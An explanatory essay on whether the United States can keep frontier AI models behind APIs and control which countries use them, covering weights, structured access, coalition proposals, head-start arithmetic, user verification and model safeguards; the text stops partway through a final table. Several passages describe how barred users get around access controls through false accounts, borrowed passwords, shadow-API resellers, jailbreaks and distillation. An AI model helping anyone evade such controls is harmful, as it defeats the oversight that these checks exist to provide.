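# Whether the United States can keep frontier AI behind an API and decide which countries use it

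## What it means to keep a model behind an API

A company can let people use its AI model over the internet while keeping the model itself on computers the company controls. Customers send requests and receive answers through an application programming interface, or API (the term here includes chat and coding products that work the same way). American developers offer most of their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, only in this way. Whoever runs the service can also refuse customers, and some American policymakers and AI developers hope to use that power in foreign policy, by giving allies the strongest American systems and denying them to adversaries, above all China. In June 2026 the US government took a step towards this when it ordered the developer Anthropic to cut foreign users off from two models. How much control an API gives depends on what the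 customer receives and whose machines the model sits on.

### Weights and requests

A trained model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers, usually billions of them or more. Training adjusts the weights over and over until the model predicts its training text well, and further rounds of training shape how it behaves. The most important property of weights for policy is that anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. GPT-2, which the American developer OpenAI announced in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?* At one byte per weight, that comes to 2.8 terabytes, so the model could be copied onto a portable hard drive, although running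 it takes a great deal of expensive hardware.

When someone sends a request to a hosted model, the text travels to a data centre, where software cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a number. Chips that hold the weights in memory put those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete, then sends the answer to the user. The weights stay in the data centre because no step requires them to leave.

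The developer can run other programs before and after the model's calculation. These might check the account, count requests, or scan the prompt or the answer for signs of danger. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to an older, weaker model, which answered instead (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The customer can't switch these programs off, because they run on someone else's computer.

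Users can learn some things about a model from its answers. Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by testing them through the API. Users can also collect answers in bulk and train another model on them. This practice, called distillation, can give the new model some of the original's abilities without access to its weights.

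### From GPT-2 to "structured access"

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and announced that the company would withhold the full version for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI first published a much smaller version. In May it released a somewhat larger one and gave the two largest to selected partners in AI and security. Later that year it published the full weights. OpenAI (2024) told the US Commerce Department that it did so because it had not observed significant misuse. The company had conceded from the start that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit who would do so first and give the field time to discuss the issue.

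A year later, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and sold access to the model. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the money would pay for research, the models were too large for most customers to run themselves, and the company could respond to misuse, whereas with an open release "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". The commercial reason came first and would have been enough by itself. At launch OpenAI approved customers individually, reviewed each application before it went live and reserved the right to terminate access for uses such as harassment and spam.

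*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives a general account of this practice. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms of a building. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what, while modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those rules by altering the system or building another like it. GPT-3 had both kinds of control behind its API. The paper explicitly excludes GPT-2's staged release from structured access, because that release only involved choosing which information to publish and when.

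Shevlane uses the chatbot DialoGPT to show the problem with publishing some information about a model and withholding the dangerous part. Researchers at Microsoft worried about the chatbot's offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The release was unusable on its own, but users who found substitute code online could use the model without restriction. No intermediate level of disclosure would have allowed only the good uses. Developers also can't take back information they have released, and anyone who receives it can pass it on.

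Shevlane's chapter is about harmful uses and says little about countries, though it does suggest denying access to governments that would use AI for political repression. In response to the complaint that structured access concentrates power in companies, it proposes that governments could regulate who gets access. A state that decides which countries may use a model would be regulating access in roughly this way, but for a different purpose.

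### The range of release

Developers have more release options than open and closed. Solaiman's 2023 paper sorted releases into six levels, from systems that outsiders may not know exist to systems with every component public. Five arrangements matter most for frontier models in 2026, and they differ in what the developer still controls.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
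|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use, by its own staff | Everything | Everything |
| Vetted customers | Requests, and which approved organisation sent them | The model, and the safeguards for each customer | Any customer's access |
| Public API | Requests, and the account they came from | The model and safeguards for everyone | An account, or the whole service |
| Hosting on a partner's cloud | What the partner agrees to pass on, which may be nothing | The model and safeguards, with the partner's help | The model, if the partner complies |
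| Published weights | Almost nothing | Future versions only | Nothing |

A single model can occupy several rows. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public and reserves Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved partners, but they are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable carries strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The two products therefore differ in the software and permissions around the weights, which Anthropic can change at any time.

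What a developer can see depends partly on its contracts. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company stores prompts and answers from its strongest models for at least 30 days, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Eligible business customers can avoid the storage for a limited time, though the live filters still apply to all their traffic. OpenAI has described using this kind of visibility, together with Microsoft, to find state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and disrupt their operations. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible with published weights, since the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. That seems right, but the hackers still got access and used the models for some time before anyone stopped them. A developer also sees accounts rather than the people using them, and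 Solaiman points out that approved users can share passwords or screens.

The company that makes a model does not always run it. Many businesses buy AI from the cloud company that already runs their other software, and Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. Such arrangements date back to at least 2020, when OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft within months of opening its own API (OpenAI, 2020). On Amazon's service, Bedrock, the model runs in Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts that the model's maker cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

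The rules on who can see customers' requests on Bedrock changed within a few months. When Fable 5 arrived there in June 2026, customers had to agree that their prompts and answers would go to Anthropic for 30 days, with human review. For every earlier model on the service, the data had stayed with AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) collected objections, including one from a German practitioner who called the condition a deal breaker. Under the later rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the data for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review it, and does not share it with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore relies on AWS to notice misuse by these customers.

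A developer can withdraw a model through a partner, at least when the partner is willing. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, citing the government's order. According to InfoQ, AWS updated its launch announcement the same day to inform customers.

A developer has less control when the customer runs the model on its own machines and closes them off. Axios (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had told a federal appeals court it has no view into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and no "kill switch". Anthropic had a motive to put this strongly, as Newsday (2026) also noted, because it was fighting the government's claim that it posed a risk to the military's supply chain. But the claim fits what Shevlane had written about software on a user's own hardware. Shevlane judged control there "an uphill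 struggle", even if the developer encrypts the weights or requires a licence key. The same problem would arise if an ally's defence ministry ran a closed model on its own isolated network, where the developer would lose most of its control over the model's use even though nobody had published the weights.

Publishing the weights is the most open way to release a model, and a developer can end up there by accident. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, as Solaiman recounts. People often call models with published weights "open source", though Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires. This makes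 little difference to access, because a user with the weights can run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards without knowing what data it was trained on.

### Who makes frontier models

Woodward and Rogoyski say that a small number of firms in the United States and China make the most capable models. The American firms they name are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. According to Mozilla, the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index on 1 September 2026 were all closed, and the next four were all open. Some companies use both approaches. OpenAI, for example, keeps its best models behind an API but has published the weights of some smaller ones.

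The best open-weight models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading models on 3 December, using an index that puts older and newer models on a common scale. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323, which put it 177 days behind. These figures cover only public releases, and Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be longer. Anyone with the hardware can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a country that loses access to Fable 5.2 through an American API loses only the difference in capability between the two models.

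### Chips, weights and use

Debates about "export controls on AI" often conflate controls on chips, weights and use. Chip controls limit who can buy the processors that train and run models. Rozenshtein notes that they account for nearly all of the history of export control in AI. Weight controls limit who may hold a copy of a model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule briefly put certain weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule. Use controls limit who may send requests to a model that stays where it is. Those who hope to share frontier AI with allies through an API and deny it to adversaries are relying on use controls.

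Controls on weights or chips do not by themselves restrict who uses a model through an API. A rule on weights would not affect an ordinary foreign API customer, who never receives them. It could have a considerable effect inside the company, since Rozenshtein points out that it would cover employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Under a rule on chips alone, a Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American processors could still pay for answers from a model running on them in an American data centre.

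Control of use still depends on the other two. A thief who copies a closed model's weights can bypass the API and needs only enough chips to run the model. Foreign developers need chips to train rival systems, which people can use without American permission. Of the three kinds of control, American law is also least settled on control of use. It has not traditionally treated a foreigner's remote use of software on American servers as an export, and Rozenshtein thinks it is far from clear that using an AI model from abroad counts as one.

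## The strategy and the premises it depends on

In its simplest form, the strategy is for American developers to keep the weights of their frontier models on machines that they or trusted partners control. The developers follow US government rules that let people in allied countries use the models through an API and bar people in adversary countries. Countries in neither group, such as India or Brazil, get conditional access or none. The United States and its allies then have capabilities that adversaries lack, and keep that advantage for long enough to matter.

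Supporters of this plan have different aims. Some want to keep a capability from adversaries permanently, some would settle for delaying it, and some care more about what the United States can get from other countries in return for access. If evidence shows that one of these aims is unachievable, another may still be achievable.

### Denial, delay and leverage

Denial means that an adversary never gets the capability, or gets it only once it is no longer dangerous. This is the most demanding aim. A terrorist group that wants help making a pathogen may need only one useful conversation with a model, so an API that blocks 95 of its 100 attempts is not enough.

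Delay means that the adversary gets the capability later than the permitted users do. Suppose a Chinese developer builds the equal of an American model nine months after the American one comes out. Denial has failed, but if Chinese hackers could not use the American model in the meantime, the United States and its allies had nine months to find and patch holes in their software before an attacker had an equivalent tool. The API restriction kept Chinese users away from the American model during those months, but it did not cause the whole gap, since the Chinese developer needed time to build in any case and chip controls may have added to that time.

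A short lead can also last indefinitely. If American developers keep releasing better models and the rival gets each new capability nine months later, permitted users stay nine months ahead.

Leverage means using access to get something from allies or non-aligned states. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Winter-Levy (2024) writes that Washington could ask a country that wants advanced chips to distance itself from the Chinese supplier Huawei, end joint military exercises with China, support American positions at the UN or open its territory to American forces. Some analysts would ask only for things related to AI, such as reporting incidents and protecting weights from theft. Offering an API instead of chips would give the United States more leverage and the other country a worse deal, because a government keeps the chips it has received if relations sour, whereas an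 API customer can lose the service within hours.

American leverage depends more on what the customer could use instead than on what adversaries have. If China built an equal model and kept it for its own army, India would still want the American one. But if a Chinese company published the weights of an equal model, India could run it without American help and would have less reason to make concessions. Chips present the same problem, and Winter-Levy expects American leverage there to shrink as Chinese production grows.

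Pursuing one aim can make another harder to achieve. A government that wants leverage over many countries has to offer them access, which gives adversaries more places to find an account they can borrow. An ally that Washington has threatened to cut off also has a reason to pay for a substitute, and if the makers of that substitute publish its weights, adversaries get it too.

### Who proposed what, and whom they would admit

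Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, by about 2030. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of building it, and he proposed two rings of partners. The inner ring would build superintelligence together, much as Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their countries' work on nuclear weapons. Countries in the outer ring would receive the peaceful benefits and a promise that the builders would not use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, these countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on uses with military potential.

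Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a similar bargain later that year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", which is closer to delaying rivals than to denying them the technology. The coalition would use AI to build military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries, until even its adversaries did better by joining than by competing.

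Amodei proposed denying adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment, not access to models. He returned to the idea in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes that coalition members share these freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. An API would be a natural way to spread the benefits under such a plan, since members could use a model without being able to pass on its weights. But chip controls alone would not stop Chinese users from using American models.

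Haydn Belfield gives access to the finished system a more definite place in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025. Belfield suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies pool money, chips, talent and energy to train frontier models together, with the computing clusters on American soil. The plan is based on the F-35 fighter programme, which sorts partner countries into three tiers. A country's tier reflects how much it pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft. In the AI version, the US government would have first access and make the decisions after consulting the other participants. Belfield ranks this arrangement above a purely private or purely American project for legitimacy and safety, and below both for feasibility.

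*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence for rival great powers, nonproliferation for terrorists and other rogue actors, and a programme for keeping America competitive. The nonproliferation part includes tracking high-end chips to stop smuggling and protecting the weights of advanced models from theft. This is denial in the strict sense, but it is aimed at rogue actors rather than China. The paper argues that every state has an interest in keeping the capabilities of advanced models from terrorists.

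In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) propose a partnership with a narrower task, which is to work out what hostile states and criminals could do with the most advanced models and to prepare defences. Because this could mean building dangerous systems in order to study them, they would start with very few members. The proposals differ greatly in whom they would admit.

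| Proposal | Admitted first | Terms for others | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Britain, Japan, South Korea, NATO and other core democracies | Peaceful benefits, including for non-democracies that give up their own projects | China, until the American lead is secure enough to offer it a deal |
| Amodei | Ideologically aligned democracies | Membership for countries that meet the coalition's standards, ideally all of them | Governments that remain committed to repression |
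| "Control" option in Winter-Levy | Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand; probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea | Perhaps membership for other advanced democracies | India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, as well as adversaries |
| Belfield | Allies that contribute, in tiers | Agreements with adversaries at a late stage | China, from the joint project |
| Zelikow and colleagues | The United States and Britain | Case-by-case decisions on other allies; a wider group of AI suppliers | China from the core, though it could join the suppliers' group |
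| Nonproliferation in Hendrycks and colleagues | No fixed club | Cooperation among states with a common interest | Terrorists and other rogue actors |

Winter-Levy draws on dozens of interviews to describe what supporters of control want, and does not endorse their list. But the list shows that calling a country an ally does not determine whether it would be included. Türkiye belongs to NATO, which would seem to place it in Aschenbrenner's inner ring, but the control club would exclude it. Zelikow and colleagues say that even membership of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the five English-speaking countries in the table, should not bring automatic entry.

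Small and large clubs each have advantages. A small club has fewer places where a spy could steal weights. According to Winter-Levy, supporters of control also fear that more countries at the frontier would mean a more frantic race, with less time for testing. A larger club brings in countries whose help the United States needs. Belfield points to the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which hold essential parts of the chip supply chain, and suggests that excluded allies might start their own project. Belfield regards this as very much their second choice, but thinks the possibility gives them some bargaining power. An API makes the choice a little easier, because Washington could let a country use a model without giving it access to the weights or the methods that produced them.

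By 21 May 2026, nearly two years after Aschenbrenner's essays, no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that most of the essays' technical predictions were doing well, while export controls had loosened. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates the Commerce Department's order on the two Anthropic models to 12 June, a day after Amodei's second essay appeared. The order shut out foreign users in general, including those in the democracies that Amodei would have admitted first.

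### Six premises

As an argument, the strategy has six premises:

1. The interface can tell permitted users from others.
2. The government has lawful and usable power to set the terms of access.
3. Outsiders cannot soon copy or steal the model.
4. Rivals cannot soon build its equal.
5. Allies accept the terms.
6. The head start is worth its cost, so the policy lasts.

All six premises are matters of degree, and how well each has to hold depends on the aim. An API that lets through one in a hundred prohibited users might be good enough to delay China's army, which would want to use a model on a large scale, but it could be useless for denying a capability to terrorists.

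The government's power over access has to be usable as well as lawful. If the only measure it can take quickly is to cut off every foreigner, it can't deny a model to China while sharing it with Japan. It also needs the companies to carry out its orders. Zelikow and colleagues observed in December 2024 that companies still had effective control of the technology, and that governments had not yet worked out how to relate to them. Speed is also a problem. Amodei wrote in a 2026 essay that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI can go from a toy to something of strategic importance in that time.

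In the premises about copying and rivals, "soon" means before permitted users have done what they wanted the head start for. How long that is depends on the use, since patching software might take months and re-equipping an army takes years. "Rivals" includes any developer outside the arrangement, not just Chinese companies, because any of them could build an equal model. An American company that published such a model's weights would also end the head start.

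Theft can also speed up a rival's own development. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that Chinese spies might steal an American laboratory's model weights or only its training methods. The weights would give China the model itself, while with the methods alone it would still have to train its own model, but could do so sooner. He thought in 2024 that poor security made both kinds of theft easy, and that China could build enough power plants and data centres to use what it stole.

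Allies would have to accept depending on a service that Washington could withdraw, and they would probably have to stop their own companies from reselling it. Under Belfield's plan, they would also help pay for the models while the United States made the final decisions. Their willingness to accept these terms matters more for leverage than any other premise, because the United States gets no concessions from a country that would rather do without the product.

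Under the last premise, the value of the head start depends on how long the policy lasts, since governments can abandon restrictions at any time. Companies lose sales from the first day, while the benefits to national security are uncertain and mostly invisible to voters. How much people will give up for a lead of a few months depends largely on what they expect from AI. Winter-Levy finds that supporters of control often expect sudden breakthroughs, which would make even a brief delay worth pursuing. Supporters of wide diffusion tend to think that AI will spread through economies and armies over decades, as electricity did, and they ask about the time gained, "To what end, and at what cost?" The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling the coalition strategy fundamentally flawed and against America's own security interests.

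### How long a head start lasts

An outsider can come to possess a given capability by four main routes. It can copy the model through its answers, steal the weights, build an equal, or download an equal that somebody else has published. The outsider needs only one of these, so the head start ends when the first route opens. In symbols,

head start = min(T_copying, T_theft, T_rival, T_release),

where each T is the time until that route opens. Suppose copying would take ten months, theft fourteen, rival development six and open release eight. The head start is six months. If the developer then spends a fortune on security and pushes theft back to forty months, the head start is still six months.

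In practice nobody knows these times in advance, so it is more useful to think about probabilities. If a hypothetical route has a 5% chance of opening in any month when it is still shut, it has a 95% chance of staying shut for one month and a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of staying shut for a year. If there are three such routes, and what happens to one has no effect on the others, the chance that all three stay shut for the year is only 16% (0.54³).

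| Independent routes, each with a 5% monthly chance of opening | Chance that all stay shut for a year | First month by whose end the head start has more likely ended than not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 14th |
| 2 | 29% | 7th |
| 3 | 16% | 5th |
| 4 | 9% | 4th |

Each risk in the example looks modest on its own, but with three routes the head start will probably end within five months. Reducing the risk on only one route does rather little to extend it. If the developer halves the monthly risk of theft to 2.5% and the other two risks stay the same, the chance that the head start lasts a full year rises from 16% to 22%. Even perfect security against theft would raise it only to 29%. Halving the risk on all three routes would raise it to 40%.

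The chance that a rival builds an equal model is low in the first weeks and rises as its engineers make progress, so a constant 5% a month gets the timing wrong even if the average is right. The routes also aren't independent. If a common cause makes them likely to open or stay shut together, the chance that all stay shut for a year is higher than 16%, although it can't exceed the 54% for a single route. A theft of training methods leaves the weights safe but raises the monthly chance that the thief's own developers catch up.

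Open release may be the route that has changed most since 2024. Aschenbrenner expected published models to trail the frontier by a couple of years and welcomed them as a way to spread the benefits. The best are now only months behind, so open release could well be the first route to become available.

The routes also differ in who gains access. If Chinese intelligence steals a model's weights and keeps them secret, the United States loses its head start over China, but North Korea and criminal gangs still don't have the model. If a developer publishes an equally capable model, anyone with the hardware can run it. Officials asking how long a head start will last therefore have to specify which rivals they mean.

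### Illicit use and possession

All four routes give the outsider a model to keep. A prohibited user can also use the original through the API, perhaps with a false name, a borrowed password or a reseller in a permitted country. The user might then need a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. But the model stays on the developer's machines and the user has no copy, so the developer can close the account or change the safeguards once it notices the breach.

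Anyone who has an equivalent model can keep using it whatever the developer does. Zelikow and colleagues consider it obvious that bad actors will remove the safeguards from any model whose weights they have.

A report that Chinese users have reached an American model through false accounts is therefore weaker evidence against the strategy than a report that a Chinese company has built its equal. How much weaker depends on what the strategy is meant to prevent. Amodei worries that an adversary with powerful AI could put the equivalent of ten million geniuses to work on military strategy and another ten million on making drones. Work on that scale would fill data centres, and it is hard to imagine anyone buying it unnoticed through false accounts. A terrorist needs far less computing and might get enough that way. Closing the account also does not erase what the user has already learned, such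 as a working method for breaking into a power company's network.

A company that uses false accounts can also collect enough of a model's answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation, and it can keep using that model after the accounts are gone.

A stolen model also has limited value, because a thief with few chips can run only a few copies and won't receive the developer's next version. These limits matter less if the model is good at AI research. Aschenbrenner feared that China could steal an automated researcher, use many copies of it to develop better models, and overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions.

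## How developers sort users and block dangerous uses

The strategy first assumes that developers can distinguish permitted users from others through an API. Developers rarely meet their customers, so they infer who a customer is from a network address, a payment method, sometimes an identity document or company registration, and later from what the account does. These often point to different countries for the same customer. Developers can also limit what a model does for all users, and reserve its most dangerous abilities for vetted customers.

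### Supported countries and network addresses

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve, and China is on neither. To enforce such a list, a developer looks up each request's IP address in a database that links addresses to places, and refuses requests from countries not on the list.

In June 2024, OpenAI announced that it would enforce its existing list of supported countries more strictly. From 9 July, it would block API traffic from unlisted countries, including China, North Korea, Iran and Russia (Caixin, *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries*, 2024). China's Alibaba and Zhipu AI promptly posted notices encouraging affected customers to switch to their own products (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The block gave China's AI companies a chance to win customers who had preferred an American model.

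An IP address shows where the connection to the AI developer's servers begins, which is usually where the user is. But traffic can pass through a computer in another country first, and then the AI developer receives only that computer's address. Ordinary business software has the same effect, since a company's server in Frankfurt may forward requests from customers on three continents. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a software developer who tried to comply with a warning from OpenAI but couldn't work out which project's API key (the code that identifies a customer's software) produced the traffic from unsupported regions.

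Usage figures can suggest that hidden users exist but can't identify them. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian notes that Singapore had the world's highest Claude use per person in April 2026 and suggests that users in China are part of the reason. They may be, but Singapore's wealth and many technology companies could also explain its high use, and the figure alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

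A location block costs little and stops anyone who doesn't try to get around it. It is weakest against those with the most reason to try, such as a foreign intelligence service.

### Payment and identity documents

Opening an Anthropic account requires a phone number, a credit card from outside China and a billing address that matches the card, according to Qian. A valid card is evidence that a bank accepted the cardholder as a customer, but it gives little evidence of where the user is now and doesn't show who else has the password.

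In April 2026 Anthropic also began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie when a particular use or a warning sign triggers the check. Matching a face to a document is much stronger evidence of identity than a payment card, because it ties the account to a real person on a particular day. But even a genuine document may not establish the user's nationality. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's programme for security professionals accepts a passport, a driver's licence, a state or provincial ID card or a national identity card. A passport shows nationality, but a driver's licence mostly shows that its holder has lived somewhere, and a Chinese citizen in London can hold a British one.

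A developer that had to sort its customers by nationality would need passports from all of them. US law defines a "foreign person" as roughly anyone who isn't a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee, so a developer applying that category would also need immigration papers. Many customers would object to handing over these documents to use a chatbot, and the developer would have to protect them from thieves, who would have strong reasons to steal them.

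An identity check also doesn't stop the person who passed it from sharing the account. Qian reports that every new layer of checks, including the selfies, has created a market for ways to pass it, though much of the evidence comes from informal conversations.

### Who owns the customer

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to cover a company's ownership as well as its location. It acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from China and other restricted countries were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new terms bar any organisation controlled through its ownership from an unsupported country, wherever it operates, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries.

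Anthropic's main reason for barring Chinese-controlled companies was that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also worried that subsidiaries would use Claude's answers to train competing models. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the measure the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had imposed its own block the year before. Anthropic's measure was new because it also applied to Chinese-controlled companies outside China, including the overseas operations that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) singled out.

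Checking ownership is fairly easy when a large, well-known group uses its own name. It is harder when a company is registered somewhere that keeps owners' names private, or when the owner is a fund with many investors. Chains of ownership also complicate the arithmetic. Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a Malaysian software firm. The Chinese group's indirect stake in the software firm is only 36%, but it controls the firm because it can outvote the other shareholders at each step. Anthropic's wording covers this case because it refers to control as well as to the 50% threshold. A developer would still have to discover the chain, and is unlikely to look for one when an account spends $40 a month.

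### The customer's own customers

People often use frontier models through other companies' products. A Japanese software firm might build Claude into a tool for writing contracts and sell the tool to 500 businesses. Anthropic would then have one customer, with a Tokyo address and Japanese owners, and might know nothing about the 500 businesses using the tool.

Developers' terms forbid customers to resell API keys, and OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that resell access from unsupported countries. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authorised channels such as Microsoft's cloud, which document where requests go, from "shadow APIs", which sell access using their own credentials and don't disclose the route. Shadow APIs bypass the developer's country restrictions. The developer may struggle to tell one from an honest software company, because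 both can appear as a busy account in a permitted country.

A government could require every business customer to check its own customers, as banks do for some transactions. The developer would then depend on thousands of companies to check properly, and some of them would lose sales by doing so.

### Hard cases

Even if a developer knew every fact about a user, the checks could still give conflicting results. The following table is for a developer that wants to bar China and admit Britain, Singapore, Japan and the United States.

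| User | By location | By residence | By nationality | By corporate control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen working for a British bank in London | Admit | Admit | Bar | Admit |
| Singaporean engineer at a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary | Admit | Admit | Admit | Bar |
| American employee of an American company, visiting Shanghai | Bar | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Buyer in Beijing who uses a Japanese reseller | Admit, on the reseller's address | No evidence | No evidence | Admit, on the reseller's ownership |

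The right answer depends on the restriction's purpose. Anthropic's argument about compulsion applies to the Singapore subsidiary, because Beijing can pressure its parent company, but not to the British bank, even though the Chinese employee there could email a useful response from the model to a friend in Shanghai. The Singaporean engineer loses access because of a shareholder, and Singapore's government might reasonably resent this if Washington had promised access to Singapore's residents.

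The legal category of foreign person sorts these people differently again. It would cover the Chinese employee in London and every British colleague who lacks American citizenship or permanent residence, but not a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in California. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that when the government's June 2026 order used this category, Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign persons from other users, so it disabled the models for everyone.

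### Watching accounts after admission

Once a user has an account, the developer can look for unusual behaviour. A request that looks innocent in one conversation may look suspicious when 300 accounts send it. Anthropic's Clio system searches for such patterns across conversations and accounts. According to Qian, it once found a network of automated accounts generating spam for search engines, which Anthropic then banned.

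This kind of monitoring depends on keeping records and having people review them. Anthropic therefore restricts its programme for security professionals on Amazon's Bedrock service, which Anthropic says does not yet support human review of automated warnings. Monitoring is also better at detecting dangerous behaviour than at identifying users from barred countries, because a barred user in Shenzhen who spends all day fixing an online shop looks much like a permitted user in Seoul doing the same.

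Developers have so many ordinary users that even a low error rate wrongly flags many of them. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to barred users. A check that catches 95% of the barred accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 950 barred accounts and flag about 100,000 ordinary ones.

| | Barred users | Permitted users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 99,990 | 100,940 |
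| Passed | 50 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The check misses 50 barred users and flags about 100,000 legitimate accounts. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts belongs to a barred user, because permitted users outnumber barred ones by almost 10,000 to one. If the developer closes every flagged account, it loses about 100,000 legitimate customers. Reviewing each account for fifteen minutes instead would take its staff about 25,000 hours, a year's work for a dozen people.

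Running a second check on the flagged accounts reduces false alarms. If it were as accurate as the first check and its errors were independent, it would cut the number of wrongly flagged accounts to about 1,000. But it would also clear 5% of the barred users the first check had caught, almost doubling the number missed to about 98. In practice the errors would overlap. Someone who travels constantly and pays with a company card might trigger both checks, and a careful intelligence officer might pass both.

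The same check works much better on a small pool with a larger share of barred users. Among 2,000 applicants to a restricted programme, 100 of them barred, it would flag 95 barred applicants and only 19 permitted ones. The developer could investigate all 114, but the other five barred applicants would still get access to the more dangerous model.

Nobody outside the companies knows the true proportions. The invented figure of 1,000 may be far too low, since Anthropic reported one network in China with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Counting accounts can also understate the number of users, because a reseller may serve hundreds of people through one account.

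### Limits on what the model will do

Some barred users will get in, so developers also use safeguards that limit what people can do with the model, whoever they are. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They also filter prompts and answers or pass risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards, as did their 5.2 successors, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before Fable's release, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough to let the public use a model of this kind. Fable, the public version, was meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive areas of biology.

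OpenAI has published a measurement that shows how the layers add up. It gave several models advanced requests about hacking, such as requests to develop a chain of exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in software), and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
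|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as ordinary customers get it | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

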